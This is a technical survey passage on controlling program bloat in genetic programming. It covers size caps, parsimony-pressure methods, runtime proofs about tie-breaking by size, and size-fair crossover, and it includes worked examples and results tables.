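The dynamic depth limit produced smaller trees on every problem without a significant loss of fitness, which is a good result for such a simple method. But with only 30 runs and a strict significance test, a modest loss could easily go unnoticed. The fixed cap solved regression more often, for instance. No method solved parity, so the results there only compare partial solutions.

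Letting the limit fall again had no clear benefit. On parity, the very heavy variant produced even smaller trees with no loss of fitness, but on regression both variants had worse fitness than the fixed cap.

The dynamic size limit mostly failed. Silva and Costa measured inviable code, the variety of programs, the number of parents copied because of the limit and the fullness of the trees, but none of these explained why. More copying went with less variety. On regression, where the depth limits caused the most copying, only about 10% to 20% of the programs in a population ended up structurally distinct. The basic depth limit still did well there, so low variety alone can't explain the size limit's failure.

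The success of the dynamic depth limit is hard to reconcile with Dignum and Poli's advice to apply caps late, since the limit is tight from the first generation and replaces oversized children with copies of their parents. Silva and Costa answer that growing quickly to the limit does harm when the limit is high and fixed. If the limit is low and rises only after an improvement, the population grows quickly into a slightly larger space that has just produced a better program, which may help the search. Dignum and Poli also studied caps on size, and the dynamic limits on size did badly, so the two sets of results may be compatible. But nobody has shown that faster early growth made the size limits fail.

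## Penalties on program size (parsimony pressure)

Parsimony pressure gives smaller programs an advantage throughout the run when the system chooses parents. All the explanations of bloat under crossover depend on larger programs becoming parents more often, and parsimony pressure directly counteracts this. A cap has no effect until a program reaches it. Under a cap of 200 nodes, a program with 190 nodes competes on the same terms as one with 20.

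Parsimony pressure stops code growth. Soule, Foster and Dickinson (1996), in *Code Growth in Genetic Programming*, compared penalizing longer programs with removing non-functional code, and only the penalty kept program size within bounds. When they removed the non-functional code, the programs grew by adding functional code that never ran. It is harder to determine how much fitness a search loses in exchange for smaller programs.

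### A fixed price per node

The simplest method, which Koza described in 1992, subtracts the same amount for every node:

penalised fitness = fitness − c · size

The constant c is the parsimony coefficient. The system selects parents by penalised fitness but checks for a solution using ordinary fitness. The table shows four programs under three values of c, where higher fitness is better.

| Size | Fitness | Penalised, c = 0.05 | Penalised, c = 0.1 | Penalised, c = 0.2 |
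|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 30 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | −2 |
| 40 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −4 |

With c = 0.05, the 30-node program comes first, which is sensible because it does as well as the 40-node program with fewer nodes. With c = 0.2, it falls behind two programs that are worse at the task. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012) warn in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* that a very low coefficient leaves bloat unchecked and a high one produces tiny, inaccurate programs. They add that the right value depends on the problem and is hard to choose.

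The effect of a fixed coefficient also changes during a run. Suppose fitness ranges from 20 to 80 at first, and size from 10 to 60 nodes. With c = 0.1, the penalties differ by at most 5 points and have little effect on selection. Later, most programs score between 95 and 96, but their sizes range from 50 to 250 nodes, so the penalties differ by up to 20 points and selection depends almost entirely on size. This is most likely on problems like regression, where late improvements are often tiny.

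In the 1990s, Hitoshi Iba and colleagues used a penalty based on minimum description length. A program's score is the number of bits needed to encode the program plus the number needed to encode its errors, and lower is better. With ten possible functions and terminals, a simple code uses about 3.3 bits per node, so an extra node is worth adding only if it saves at least 3.3 bits on the errors. The encoding sets the size penalty, so c doesn't have to be guessed, but the result still depends on how one chooses to encode programs and errors.

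### A coefficient that changes with the population

Byoung-Tak Zhang and Heinz Mühlenbein adjusted c in every generation and reported some benefits in 1995. Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, derived a formula for it from the size-change equation, which gives the expected growth under crossover. When the system picks parents in proportion to their scores, the derivation is short:

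- Without a penalty, expected growth is Cov(size, fitness) / mean fitness.
- The penalty replaces fitness with fitness − c · size. Since the covariance of size with itself is its variance, the top of the fraction becomes Cov(size, fitness) − c · Var(size).
- Expected growth is zero when this difference is zero, which gives

c = Cov(size, fitness) / Var(size)

The four programs have a mean size of 25 and a mean fitness of 3. The products of each program's deviations from these means are 30, 0, 5 and 15, which average to a covariance of 12.5. The squared deviations in size are 225, 25, 25 and 225, which average to a variance of 125. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives c = 0.1.

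Without a penalty, average program size should grow by 12.5/3, or about 4.2 nodes, in the next generation. With the penalty, the scores are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so only the 20-node and 30-node programs become parents. Their average size is 25 nodes, so the expected growth is zero.

This coefficient, c, is the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against size. Subtracting c · size from a program's fitness removes the part that its size would predict, and programs compete on what remains. The 40-node program is one of the two fittest and the 10-node program is the least fit of the four, but both score zero after the subtraction, so neither becomes a parent.

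Losing the 40-node program does little harm here, because the 30-node program is just as fit. But if the 40-node program had a fitness of 5, making it the fittest, the formula would give c = 0.13 and penalised scores of −0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. The fittest program would then rank third, behind the two medium-sized ones. The method keeps the average size steady, but it doesn't guarantee that the fittest program keeps any advantage.

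Negative scores can't serve as proportions, but adding the same constant to every score makes them positive without changing the covariance. With tournaments, the formula doesn't reduce growth to exactly zero, because selection depends only on the order of the scores. In the second example, tournaments of two would still produce growth of 1.25 nodes, compared with 6.25 without the penalty.

The same algebra can make the average size change by a chosen amount. To change it by d nodes in one generation, the coefficient is

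c = (Cov(size, fitness) − d · mean fitness) / (Var(size) − d · mean size)

For the original four programs and d = 2, this gives (12.5 − 6)/(125 − 50), or about 0.087, and the expected average rises from 25 to 27 nodes.

Poli and McPhee report tight control of average program size, even when they made it grow and shrink within a run. They tested several targets in 500-generation runs on the 6-multiplexer. One kept the average at 150 nodes, another moved it in a wave between 100 and 200, and a third raised it by one node per generation. With the basic formula, the average drifted slightly because the formula does not correct random deviations, as a fixed target does.

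Another version applied no penalty until the average program size reached 250 nodes, then held the average there. This is probably the most useful version for problems like the artificial ant, where programs may have to grow before they can succeed. However, controlling size doesn't by itself show that the search finds better programs.

### Size as a tie-breaker

Lexicographic parsimony pressure ranks programs by fitness and uses size only to break ties, in favor of the smaller program. The order for the four programs is 30, 40, 20 and 10 nodes. This method has no coefficient to choose.

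This works only when ties in fitness are common, as they are on the 6-multiplexer, which has 65 possible scores. If every program has a different fitness, size has no effect, according to the notes for ECJ, a free software toolkit for evolutionary computation.

If size only breaks ties in fitness, a 500-node program beats a 20-node program on symbolic regression when its error is smaller by a billionth. Neutral changes do produce some ties, but often between close relatives, and the smaller relative may still lose to a much larger program that is slightly fitter.

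Luke and Panait proposed bucketing to create more ties. In direct bucketing, the system sorts the population by fitness and divides it into a chosen number of buckets. It fills the lowest bucket with the worst programs, then adds any others that are exactly as fit as the best program already there. It fills the next buckets the same way until no programs are left. A program's bucket number then replaces its fitness, so the smaller of two programs in the same bucket wins.

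The number of buckets determines how large a difference in fitness the method can ignore. With 1,000 programs and 25 buckets, each bucket holds about 40 programs, so the best program in the population loses to the 40th best if the 40th is smaller. With 250 buckets, a bucket may hold only four programs, and fitness decides most contests.

Ratio bucketing makes the buckets smaller towards the top. The lowest bucket holds the worst 1/R of the population, the next holds the worst 1/R of the remaining programs, and so on. With R = 2 and 1,000 programs, the buckets hold about 500, 250, 125 and fewer, down to a single program. Size therefore matters less the better the programs are. But the lowest bucket has little influence on which programs become parents, since all seven programs in a tournament come from the bottom half less than 1% of the time.

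### Separate contests for fitness and size

A double tournament selects each parent in two rounds, one on size and one on fitness, instead of combining the two measures. In ECJ's recommended version, small tournaments on size choose seven finalists, and the fittest finalist becomes the parent. The order can also be reversed, so that tournaments on fitness choose the finalists and the smallest finalist becomes the parent.

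Always choosing the smaller of two programs in the first round would put strong pressure on size, so Luke and Panait allowed tournaments with a fractional number of entrants. With a tournament size of 1.4, two programs compete 40% of the time, and a randomly chosen program advances unopposed the other 60%. The smaller of two random programs therefore advances 70% of the time.

This limits the disadvantage of being large. The largest program in the population can reach the final only when it is unopposed, so it gets there about 0.6 times as often as it would if size didn't matter. The smallest program gets there 1.4 times as often. Only fitness decides the final. If both are the largest in their populations, a program 1,000 nodes above the average has the same disadvantage as one 100 nodes above it, whereas a linear penalty keeps increasing with size.

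A proportional tournament has only one round, but size sometimes decides the winner instead of fitness. ECJ's suggested setting uses fitness 80% of the time. In the other 20%, the smallest of seven programs becomes the parent, however poor it is. If a population of 1,000 contains one useless program that consists of a single leaf, that program will become a parent about 1.4 times in every 1,000 selections. The average program is selected once, so useless leaves can spread at first.

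### Pareto selection

Pareto selection treats fitness and size as separate goals. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. Among the four programs, the 30-node program dominates the 40-node one because it is equally fit and smaller. No program dominates any of the other three, so they form the Pareto front, the set of programs with the best available trade-offs.

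This is useful at the end of a run, because the user gets a range of programs, from short and crude to long and accurate, and can compare them before deciding how much extra length to accept for more accuracy. But during the run, Pareto dominance does not rank the 30-node program with a fitness of 4 above the 10-node program with a fitness of 1.

Systems use dominance to choose parents in different ways. Katya Rodríguez-Vázquez and colleagues (1997) ranked each program by how many others dominated it. Anikó Ekárt and Sándor Németh (2001) instead drew a candidate and a random group of other programs. The candidate became a parent if no program in the group dominated it. Otherwise, the system drew another candidate.

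A larger comparison group makes this selection stricter. If 10% of the population dominates a program, that program passes against a group of two 81% of the time, but against a group of ten only 35% of the time.

### Rejecting programs before running them

Riccardo Poli introduced the Tarpeian method in 2003 and named it after the cliff from which the ancient Romans threw criminals. Before running a new generation, the system measures the size of every program and gives a random share of those above the average size the worst possible fitness, without running them. The other large programs receive no size penalty, so the method needs no coefficient to convert nodes into points of fitness.

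Saving computation is an important part of the method's appeal. If a population is made up equally of the four example sizes and the system rejects 30% of the programs of above-average size, it avoids 15% of the evaluations and 21% of the node executions. The second figure is higher because the 30-node and 40-node programs contain 70% of the code. According to the notes for ECJ, the method requires fairly heavy computation compared with others if the system evaluates the rejected programs anyway, but is competitive in total number of evaluations if it skips them.

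The method can also reject a program that solves the problem. At a rejection rate of 30%, it has a 30% chance of discarding a new solution of above-average size before evaluating it. Dabhi and Chaudhary consider the method too aggressive at high rates because it ignores how good a large program is.

*Covariant Tarpeian Method for Bloat Control in Genetic Programming* (Poli, 2010) uses the size-change equation to help set the rejection rate. For the four programs, multiplying each one's fitness by its difference from the average size gives −15, −15, 20 and 60. The small programs contribute −30 in total, which lowers the next generation's expected average size, and the large ones contribute 80, which raises it. If parents are chosen in proportion to fitness, expected growth in a large population stops when only 30/80 of the large programs survive, a rejection rate of 62.5%.

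This rule would be severe on some programs, including the two fittest in the example. But unlike the linear penalty with c = 0.1, it lets the surviving 40-node programs keep their full advantage over the 10-node ones. The calculation also needs fitness values for programs that the system is meant to avoid running, so in practice it has to use estimates.

### Luke and Panait's comparison

Luke and Panait tested these methods in *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming* (2006). They used four problems: the artificial ant, the 11-bit multiplexer, 5-bit parity and symbolic regression. Each population had 1,000 programs, and they added each method to Koza's depth cap of 17. The notes for ECJ give the settings that worked well:

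| Method | Suggested setting |
|---|---|
| Linear penalty | 32 · error + size, with lower scores better |
| Ratio bucketing | R = 2 for the ant, multiplexer and regression; R = 6 for parity |
| Double tournament | Size first, with 1.4 entrants; then fitness, with 7 |
| Proportional tournament | Fitness decides 80% of the time |
| Direct bucketing | 25 buckets for regression; 100 for the ant; 250 for the multiplexer and parity |
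| Tarpeian method | Reject 30% of above-average-sized programs |

The linear penalty performed best across the problems. Ratio bucketing came close, and double tournaments also did well. Plain tie-breaking failed on symbolic regression. Luke and Panait found no number of buckets that suited all the problems, so direct bucketing needed more tuning than most methods.

The success of the linear penalty is somewhat surprising, because a coefficient of 32, which makes one unit of error worth 32 nodes, penalizes size much more strongly on some problems than on others. If the error is a count of mistakes, the full range of scores is worth 1,024 nodes on 5-bit parity, 2,848 on the Santa Fe ant trail and 65,536 on the 11-bit multiplexer. Relative to the range of scores, the penalty is therefore 64 times weaker on the multiplexer than on parity. A linear penalty may be less sensitive to the choice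 of coefficient than it is reputed to be, at least when it's fairly weak and a cap prevents the worst growth.

A fixed value still limits accuracy on regression. With this setting, an extra node must reduce the error by more than 1/32, or about 0.03, to improve the score. Once the available improvements are smaller than that, selection will favor shorter programs.

Combining the depth cap with a penalty typically gave better results than using either alone. This makes sense because the penalty favours smaller programs even among those well within the cap, while the cap stops large programs that get past a weak penalty. It's reasonable to keep a cap when adding parsimony pressure, although according to the notes, a depth limit below 17 often works better.

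The ranking of the methods is less certain than the case for combining them. Luke and Panait chose the settings on the same four problems that they used for the comparison, which helps methods with adjustable parameters. A user with a different problem won't know the best setting in advance, so the double tournament may be a safer choice than the linear penalty.

### A later comparison on regression

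Naik and Dabhi (2013), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming*, used ECJ to test four of the methods on six regression problems. They also used populations of 1,000 and a depth cap of 17, and ran each method 40 times for 50 generations. Fitness was 1/(1 + error), so higher is better, and tree size is the size of the best program. The table gives the range of their reported results across settings for three of the problems.

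| Method | x⁴ + x³ + x² + x: fitness | Nodes | x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x²: fitness | Nodes | Five-variable formula: fitness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bucketing | 0.140–0.160 | 17–19 | 0.081–0.087 | 36–41 | 0.0485–0.0488 | 33–35 |
| Ratio bucketing | 0.134–0.150 | 17–20 | 0.081–0.109 | 35–41 | 0.0483–0.0489 | 34–39 |
| Double tournament | 0.140–0.152 | 17–19 | 0.083–0.091 | 36–39 | 0.0481–0.0485 | 29–32 |
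| Tarpeian method | 0.121–0.146 | 14–16 | 0.022–0.038 | 25–28 | 0.0466–0.0469 | 14–17 |

The Tarpeian method gave the smallest trees on all three problems. On the five-variable formula, it halved their size, and fitness fell by only about 4%. But on x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x², fitness fell by more than half. Some of this drop may be due to measurement, if Naik and Dabhi included the rejected programs in their averages. That can't explain all of it, because even at the highest rejection rate the system rejects only half of the larger-than-average programs, and fitness at that rate was about 75% lower than with direct bucketing.

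Other results are harder to interpret. On the formula x²y + xy + y, the best trees averaged 17.3 nodes with the Tarpeian method off (a rejection rate of zero). At a rejection rate of 50%, they averaged 19.4 nodes and had lower fitness. For a similar formula with larger coefficients, four of the five Tarpeian results match those for x⁴ + x³ + x² + x to every decimal place, so at least one set probably contains copying errors.

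Naik and Dabhi also combined the Tarpeian method with a double tournament and reported better results than with the double tournament alone. The combination is plausible because the Tarpeian method acts before evaluation and the double tournament acts during selection. However, the conflicting figures make this study weak evidence for choosing between the methods.

### Collapse to tiny programs

Parsimony pressure sometimes makes the average results of GP worse. In *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure on Populations in Genetic Programming*, Soule and Foster (1998) found that this can happen even when the penalty works in some populations, because others collapse to tiny programs and their poor results outweigh the good ones in the average.

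For example, suppose that runs without a penalty reach an average fitness of 70. With a penalty, 30 of 50 runs reach 80, but the other 20 reach only 10. The penalty improves most of the runs and ruins the rest, but a reader who saw only the average of 52 might conclude that it makes each run somewhat worse. A user who has time for several runs and keeps the best program might do well with this penalty, but a user with time for only one run would be taking a large risk.

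Soule and Foster also showed that the relationship between size and performance within a population partly indicates whether that population will succeed. The size-change equation helps to explain why. When parents are selected in proportion to penalised fitness, average program size is expected to fall whenever the penalty coefficient c is greater than Cov(size, fitness)/Var(size). A fixed coefficient can therefore start to shrink programs just because the link between size and fitness weakens.

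Shrinkage may stop before it does much harm. In the example with four programs, a coefficient of 0.15 gives the 20-node program the best penalized fitness, because the 10-node program's lower raw fitness outweighs the ten nodes it saves. With a coefficient above 0.2, the 10-node program scores best, and nothing in this small population stops the collapse.

Parsimony pressure is especially risky on parity problems because small programs all have the same fitness. A program that ignores one of the five inputs gets exactly half of the 32 cases right, since changing that input changes the correct answer but not the program's output. With functions of two arguments, a program needs at least nine nodes to include all five inputs. All smaller programs score 16, so even the slightest size penalty, or breaking ties by size, makes a single leaf the best of them.

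Lowering the penalty coefficient doesn't help once a population has shrunk to single leaves. Crossover between single leaves can't produce larger programs, so selection has no variation in size to act on. To grow programs again, the system needs either mutation that can insert new subtrees or a new starting population.

Pareto selection can collapse in the same way, even though it has no coefficient. Only a fitter leaf can dominate another leaf, so the best leaf always stays on the front, however badly it performs. Crossover also keeps producing new leaves, while long, accurate programs are hard to improve and usually have worse children. Copies of the smallest programs can therefore accumulate until they crowd out the rest.

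### Protecting the search from the penalty

One remedy is to penalise size only after the search has found a good program. In 1998, Langdon suggested evolving a suitable program first and then adding small size as a second goal, so that programs shrink while still fitting the data. Tatiana Kalganova and Julian Miller used a similar rule for electronic circuits in 1999. A circuit received up to 100 points for correct outputs, and only a fully correct circuit received extra points for each unused gate.

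Delaying the size penalty until a second stage keeps it from interfering with the search for a first solution, but doesn't make that search any faster. On problems where the system never finds an exact solution, the user also has to decide when fitness is good enough to start the second stage.

Conor Ryan's "pygmies and civil servants" method (1994) applies the penalty to only half of the parents. The system keeps one list ranked by fitness alone and another ranked by a combination of fitness and size, and each crossover takes one parent from each. A large, very fit program therefore keeps its place on the first list however strong the penalty is, while the second list supplies shorter code.

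Ekárt and Németh relaxed the definition of dominance in Pareto selection to stop very small programs from taking over early in a run. They let a program count as non-dominated even if it was slightly larger than a rival, provided its fitness was no worse. This gave programs some room to grow.

In 2004, Liviu Panait and Luke combined Pareto dominance with lexicographic ordering, which restores a preference between fitness and program size. The ECJ notes list a biased form of multi-objective selection among the methods that perform well on many problems.

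Edwin de Jong, Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack concluded in 2001 that selection on fitness and size also needs a way to keep the population diverse. Without one, the search can easily settle on programs that are too small to solve the problem. Their tests with added diversity gave encouraging results on parity, the problem on which small programs are hardest to tell apart. In 2007, Khaled Badran and Peter Rockett recommended mutation for the same purpose, because it can add new subtrees to a population that would otherwise collapse to single-node programs.

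## What has been proved about tie-breaking by size

Runtime analysis uses proofs instead of experiments to determine how long a search takes. Researchers simplify the algorithm and the task until they can calculate the expected number of steps to a perfect solution. Durrett, Neumann and O'Reilly (2010) began this work for GP. Much of the later work concerns tie-breaking by size (lexicographic parsimony pressure) on tasks where ties in fitness are common. The proofs show that breaking ties by size can help a search or make success impossible.

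### The (1+1) GP

The (1+1) GP keeps a single tree. In each step it mutates a copy of the tree and keeps the copy if its fitness is no worse. A mutation makes one of three changes, each with probability 1/3:

- **Substitute:** replace a random leaf with a random new one.
- **Insert:** add a random new leaf beside a random existing one, under a new function node.
- **Delete:** remove a random leaf and the function node above it.

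Some versions make exactly one change per step, while others make a random number that averages two. There is no crossover and no population.

With tie-breaking, a copy of equal fitness replaces the original only if it isn't larger. The search therefore still accepts neutral deletions but rejects neutral insertions.

### ORDER and MAJORITY

In 1998, David Goldberg and Una-May O'Reilly introduced two test functions that score a tree without running it. Every internal node is a "join" that computes nothing, and each leaf is one of n variables or its negation, such as x₁ or ¬x₁. Size here means the number of leaves.

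ORDER reads the leaves from left to right and gives a point for each variable that appears before its first negation. It imitates conditional statements, where one piece of code can stop another from running. MAJORITY gives a point for each variable that appears at least once and at least as often as its negation. It imitates tasks like regression, where many pieces add up to the answer.

A tree with the leaves x₁, x₁, ¬x₁, ¬x₂, x₂, x₃ scores 2 on ORDER, because ¬x₂ comes before x₂, and a perfect 3 on MAJORITY. Its first four leaves are redundant on MAJORITY, since deleting any one of them leaves the score at 3. The smallest perfect tree has only the leaves x₁, x₂ and x₃.

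### The bounds

In the table, T_init is the number of leaves at the start and T_max is the largest number the tree reaches. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Function | Expected steps with tie-breaking | Expected steps without it |
|---|---|---|
| ORDER | T_init + n log n | At most n · T_max |
| MAJORITY | T_init + n log n | At least T_init + n log n; at most T_init log T_init + n (log n)³ |

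Frank Neumann proved the bounds with tie-breaking for one change per step in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Multi-Objective Genetic Programming* (2012). *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (Doerr, Lagodzinski and colleagues, 2018) extended these bounds to several changes per step and proved the bounds for MAJORITY without tie-breaking. The journal version, *The impact of lexicographic parsimony pressure for ORDER/MAJORITY on the run time* (2020), gives the same results.

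With tie-breaking, the first term is the time to clear out a bad starting tree, and the second is the time to collect the variables. An insertion adds a particular missing variable with probability 1/3 · 1/(2n) = 1/(6n). If m variables are missing, the next one takes 6n/m steps on average. These waits add up to about 6n(ln n + 0.58) steps, or 3,100 steps for 100 variables and an empty starting tree.

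When a step can make several changes, redundant leaves can enter the tree along with a useful one. Doerr and colleagues proved that this doesn't change the order of growth of the run time, because fitness can rise at most n times and deletions remove the extra leaves quickly enough. The explicit bound in their proof is about 565,000 steps for the same 100 variables, so these results show how time grows with the task better than they predict the length of a run.

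Neumann also analysed a version with Pareto selection on fitness and size. Its bound is n · T_init + n² log n, which is n times larger, but the user gets the whole Pareto front.

It is less clear how much tie-breaking speeds up the search. With a single variable, MAJORITY takes at least T_init log T_init steps in the worst case without tie-breaking, and only about T_init with it. For larger n, *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2019) lists whether tie-breaking improves the order of growth as an open problem. It also lists the size of T_max on ORDER as open, so the bound for ORDER doesn't guarantee a fast search without a size limit.

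### How redundant leaves slow the search

Insertions and deletions are equally likely, so copies are on average the same size as the original. The tree grows because selection sometimes rejects a smaller copy where it would have accepted a larger one.

Growth then makes useful deletions rarer. Suppose a tree for MAJORITY has T leaves, and one variable has v more negated leaves than positive ones. Insertions are as likely to widen this gap as to narrow it. Deletions are more likely to remove a negated leaf than a positive one, so they narrow the gap by an average of v/(3T) leaves per step. With a gap of four, this is one leaf every 75 steps in a tree of 100 leaves, but one every 750 steps in a tree of 1,000.

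On ORDER, useful insertions can become rarer too. If the first leaf is ¬x₁, an inserted x₁ scores only if it lands at the far left. With n variables and T leaves, the probability of this in a given step is 1/(12nT), or once in 12,000 steps on average for ten variables and 100 leaves. A variable missing from the tree can go anywhere, so a useful insertion of it happens once in 60 steps on average.

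Doerr and colleagues showed that this slowdown stays mild on MAJORITY. Selection can reject a single change only if it affects a variable with no positive leaves to spare. The number of spare leaves changes at random and seldom returns to zero, so rejections are rare. If the starting tree has at least n (log n)² leaves, it will probably grow by no more than a constant factor before the search succeeds. The final tree can still be much larger than necessary, and Doerr and colleagues recommend some bloat control for anyone who wants a small solution.

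Rejecting all neutral changes would be worse than breaking ties by size. If a MAJORITY tree contains three copies of ¬x₁ and no x₁, no single change gains the point for x₁. A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck there, while a search that breaks ties by size can delete the negations one at a time. But some tasks need neutral insertions, which tie-breaking by size rejects.

### A task that tie-breaking makes impossible

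*Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues, 2018) defines +c-MAJORITY, a harder version of MAJORITY in which a variable scores only if it outnumbers its negation by at least c. With c = 2, a variable that is missing from the tree needs two positive leaves to score. Adding the first x₁ makes the tree larger without raising its score, so tie-breaking rejects the change and the tree never accumulates the two leaves it needs.

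If c is greater than 1 and the starting tree has fewer than n leaves, the search with tie-breaking provably never finds a perfect tree. For c = 2, this follows from the difference between the number of leaves and the number of variables that score. The difference starts below n. It never rises, because a step adds at most one leaf and tie-breaking accepts a larger tree only if at least one more variable scores. A perfect tree has at least 2n leaves and n scoring variables, so its difference is at least n, and the search can't reach it.

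Without tie-breaking, single copies can stay in the tree until a second copy is added. Kötzing and colleagues tested this with c = 2, starting trees of 10n leaves and 100 runs for each value of n. The search without tie-breaking succeeded in roughly 28 n log n evaluations. With tie-breaking it always failed, even though these starting trees were too large for the proof to apply. The success without tie-breaking is an experimental result, although Lissovoi and Oliveto describe it as proven.

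Adding both copies in one step would avoid the problem, but the chance of adding c particular leaves at once falls as n⁻ᶜ.

### A task that needs tie-breaking

Tie-breaking has the opposite effect on 2/3-SUPERMAJORITY, another function from the same paper. A variable scores only if at least two-thirds of its leaves are positive. Its score is then 2 − 2⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of positive leaves minus the number of negations. In the six-leaf tree from earlier, x₁ has two positive leaves and one negation, so it scores 1.5. With 0 for x₂ and 1.5 for x₃, the tree's total is 3.

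Each further copy of a scoring variable improves fitness, but by less than the one before. A second x₃ raises that variable's score from 1.5 to 1.75, and a third raises it to 1.875. Trees therefore keep growing for ever smaller gains. Tie-breaking by size doesn't prevent this, because it only applies between trees of equal fitness.

Without tie-breaking, variables that don't score also accumulate leaves. Positive leaves and negations arrive equally often, and deletions are too rare in a huge tree to clear them out. As a variable gains leaves, it becomes very unlikely that at least two-thirds of them will be positive. If each leaf were a fair coin toss, the chance would be 50% with three leaves, 5% with 30, and less than one in 100 million with 300. Kötzing and colleagues proved that if the starting tree's size is proportional to n, a fixed share of the variables will almost certainly never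 score.

When ties are broken by size, the search can't add useless leaves, and it gradually deletes the ones it already has. Once they are gone, a single x₁ is enough for x₁ to score. It has been proved that, for any ε > 0, a search starting with fewer than n leaves very probably gets every variable to score within n^(2+ε) steps.

A rough calculation shows why this takes so long. If a third of the steps add a leaf, the tree has about t/3 leaves after t steps, and the chance of deleting a particular useless leaf in the next step is about 1/t. The chance that this leaf survives from step n to step t is then n/t. With up to n useless leaves, t has to exceed n² before all of them are likely to be gone.

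### Concatenation crossover

Kötzing and colleagues then added a population and a simple crossover to the search with tie-breaking. The method works as follows:

1. Create a population of random trees.
2. Run the (1+1) GP with tie-breaking on each tree for long enough to remove nearly all redundant leaves.
3. Pair each tree with a random partner and join the two whole trees under a new root.
4. Run the (1+1) GP with tie-breaking on the joined tree, and replace the first parent if the result is at least as fit.

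On +2-MAJORITY, one tree might contain x₁, x₁ and another x₂, x₂, x₃, x₃. Joining them gives a tree in which all three variables count toward fitness. Each pair is already complete, so deleting a literal from it would lower fitness, and tie-breaking by size would not apply.

The pairs come mostly from the random starting trees. In a random tree with n leaves, a given variable outnumbers its negation by at least two about 6% of the time. With 100 variables and 200 trees, the expected number of variables that score in none of the trees is about 0.0005. Crossover then brings these variables together. If some variable had no complete pair in any tree after the first clean-up, crossover would have no pair to copy for that variable.

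| Function | (1+1) GP with tie-breaking | (1+1) GP without it | Concatenation crossover with tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| +c-MAJORITY, c above 1 | Fails (proof) | Succeeds (experiment) | Succeeds (proof) |
| 2/3-MAJORITY, without the bonus for extra copies | Succeeds (proof) | Succeeds, but more slowly (experiment) | Succeeds (proof) |
| 2/3-SUPERMAJORITY | Succeeds (proof) | Fails (proof) | Succeeds (proof) |

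With a population size proportional to log n, the method very probably solves +c-MAJORITY and 2/3-MAJORITY in about n (log n)³ steps. The proof for 2/3-SUPERMAJORITY covers a version without substitutions.

### Real tasks and stronger penalties

None of these proofs covers a population under subtree crossover on a real task, so the results don't carry over directly to ordinary GP. The test functions ignore the shape of the tree, while in a real program the effect of a piece of code depends on its position. Concatenation crossover keeps all of both parents. Subtree crossover can insert, in one step, several leaves that belong together, which might avoid the trap in +c-MAJORITY, but it also removes code that may be essential.

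The bounds also count steps rather than computing time, so they understate the benefit of keeping trees small.

The proofs of success don't apply to penalties stronger than a tie-break. If the penalty on MAJORITY is more than one point per leaf, deleting a variable's only leaf improves the penalised score, and the tree shrinks until it is empty. The failure on +2-MAJORITY still occurs with any fixed penalty per leaf when each step makes one change, because the search still rejects a lone x₁ and the number of leaves minus the number of scoring variables still can't rise.

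As a gentler alternative, Doerr and colleagues suggest making deletions more likely than insertions. This would favour smaller trees while still allowing neutral insertions, so a lone x₁ could survive for a while. They did not prove how well it works.

*Evolving Boolean Functions with Conjunctions and Disjunctions via Genetic Programming* (2019) analyses the (1+1) GP on programs with real inputs and outputs, using a size cap instead of tie-breaking. The target is a conjunction, which is true only when all of its variables are true. With a cap of eight leaves, the search has some chance of reaching a tree that joins four copies of (x₁ AND x₂) with OR, and it can never leave that tree. The cap blocks every insertion, deleting one x₂ turns the whole expression into x₁, which is further from the target, and no single substitution helps. The expected time to a solution is therefore infinite.

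Tie-breaking would reject the duplicate code when the search tried to add it, but once the copies were there, it couldn't remove them one leaf at a time. Later experiments in *(1+1) Genetic Programming With Functionally Complete Instruction Sets Can Evolve Boolean Conjunctions* (2023) support the concern that a search that can delete only single leaves can get stuck under a cap. The search was faster without a cap, but the cap left fewer unwanted ORs in the final program.

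## Controlling the spread of sizes and removing dead code

Caps and size penalties act on programs that crossover has already made. A system can also change how it makes child programs, control how many programs of each size it keeps, or delete dead code.

### Size-fair crossover

Ordinary crossover chooses the subtree it inserts without regard to the size of the one it removes, so it tends to replace a small branch with a larger one. This tendency is the basis of the removal bias theory. Langdon's *Size Fair and Homologous Tree Genetic Programming Crossovers* (1999) introduced an operator that matches the two sizes.

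Size-fair crossover picks a point in the first parent as usual and counts the nodes, s, in the subtree it will remove. It then chooses the replacement from the second parent in three steps:

1. It excludes every subtree with more than 2s + 1 nodes, so the child can have at most s + 1 nodes more than its first parent.
2. It picks a size for the replacement. The chance of picking exactly s nodes is 1/s.
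3. It picks at random among the subtrees of the chosen size.

In the second step, all the longer sizes have the same probability, and so do all the shorter ones. Suppose n longer sizes are available and would add a nodes on average, while the shorter ones would take away b nodes on average. Each longer size then has the probability

p = (1 − 1/s) / (n · (1 + a/b))

and the shorter sizes share what is left. If the second parent has no shorter subtree or no longer one, the replacement has exactly s nodes, so a leaf always replaces a leaf.

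For example, suppose the removed subtree has 5 nodes and the second parent contains subtrees of 1, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 nodes. The operator excludes size 13, which leaves five sizes.

| Nodes inserted | Change in size | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 23% |
| 3 | −2 | 23% |
| 5 | 0 | 20% |
| 7 | +2 | 17% |
| 11 | +6 | 17% |

Size-fair crossover conserves program size on average at each crossover point, including those in small inviable subtrees, whereas ordinary crossover does so only over the whole population. With size-fair crossover, children that keep their parent's fitness therefore no longer tend to be longer than the parent.

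Langdon compared the operators over 50 generations without a size or depth cap, using 50 runs for each combination. The first programs averaged about 14 nodes.

| Problem | Final mean size, ordinary crossover | Final mean size, size-fair | Runs solved, ordinary crossover | Runs solved, size-fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁵ − 2x³ + x | 752 | 116 | 39 | 38 |
| x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² | 735 | 119 | 13 | 7 |
| 6-multiplexer | 731 | 138 | 39 | 47 |
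| 11-multiplexer | 684 | 176 | 37 | 49 |

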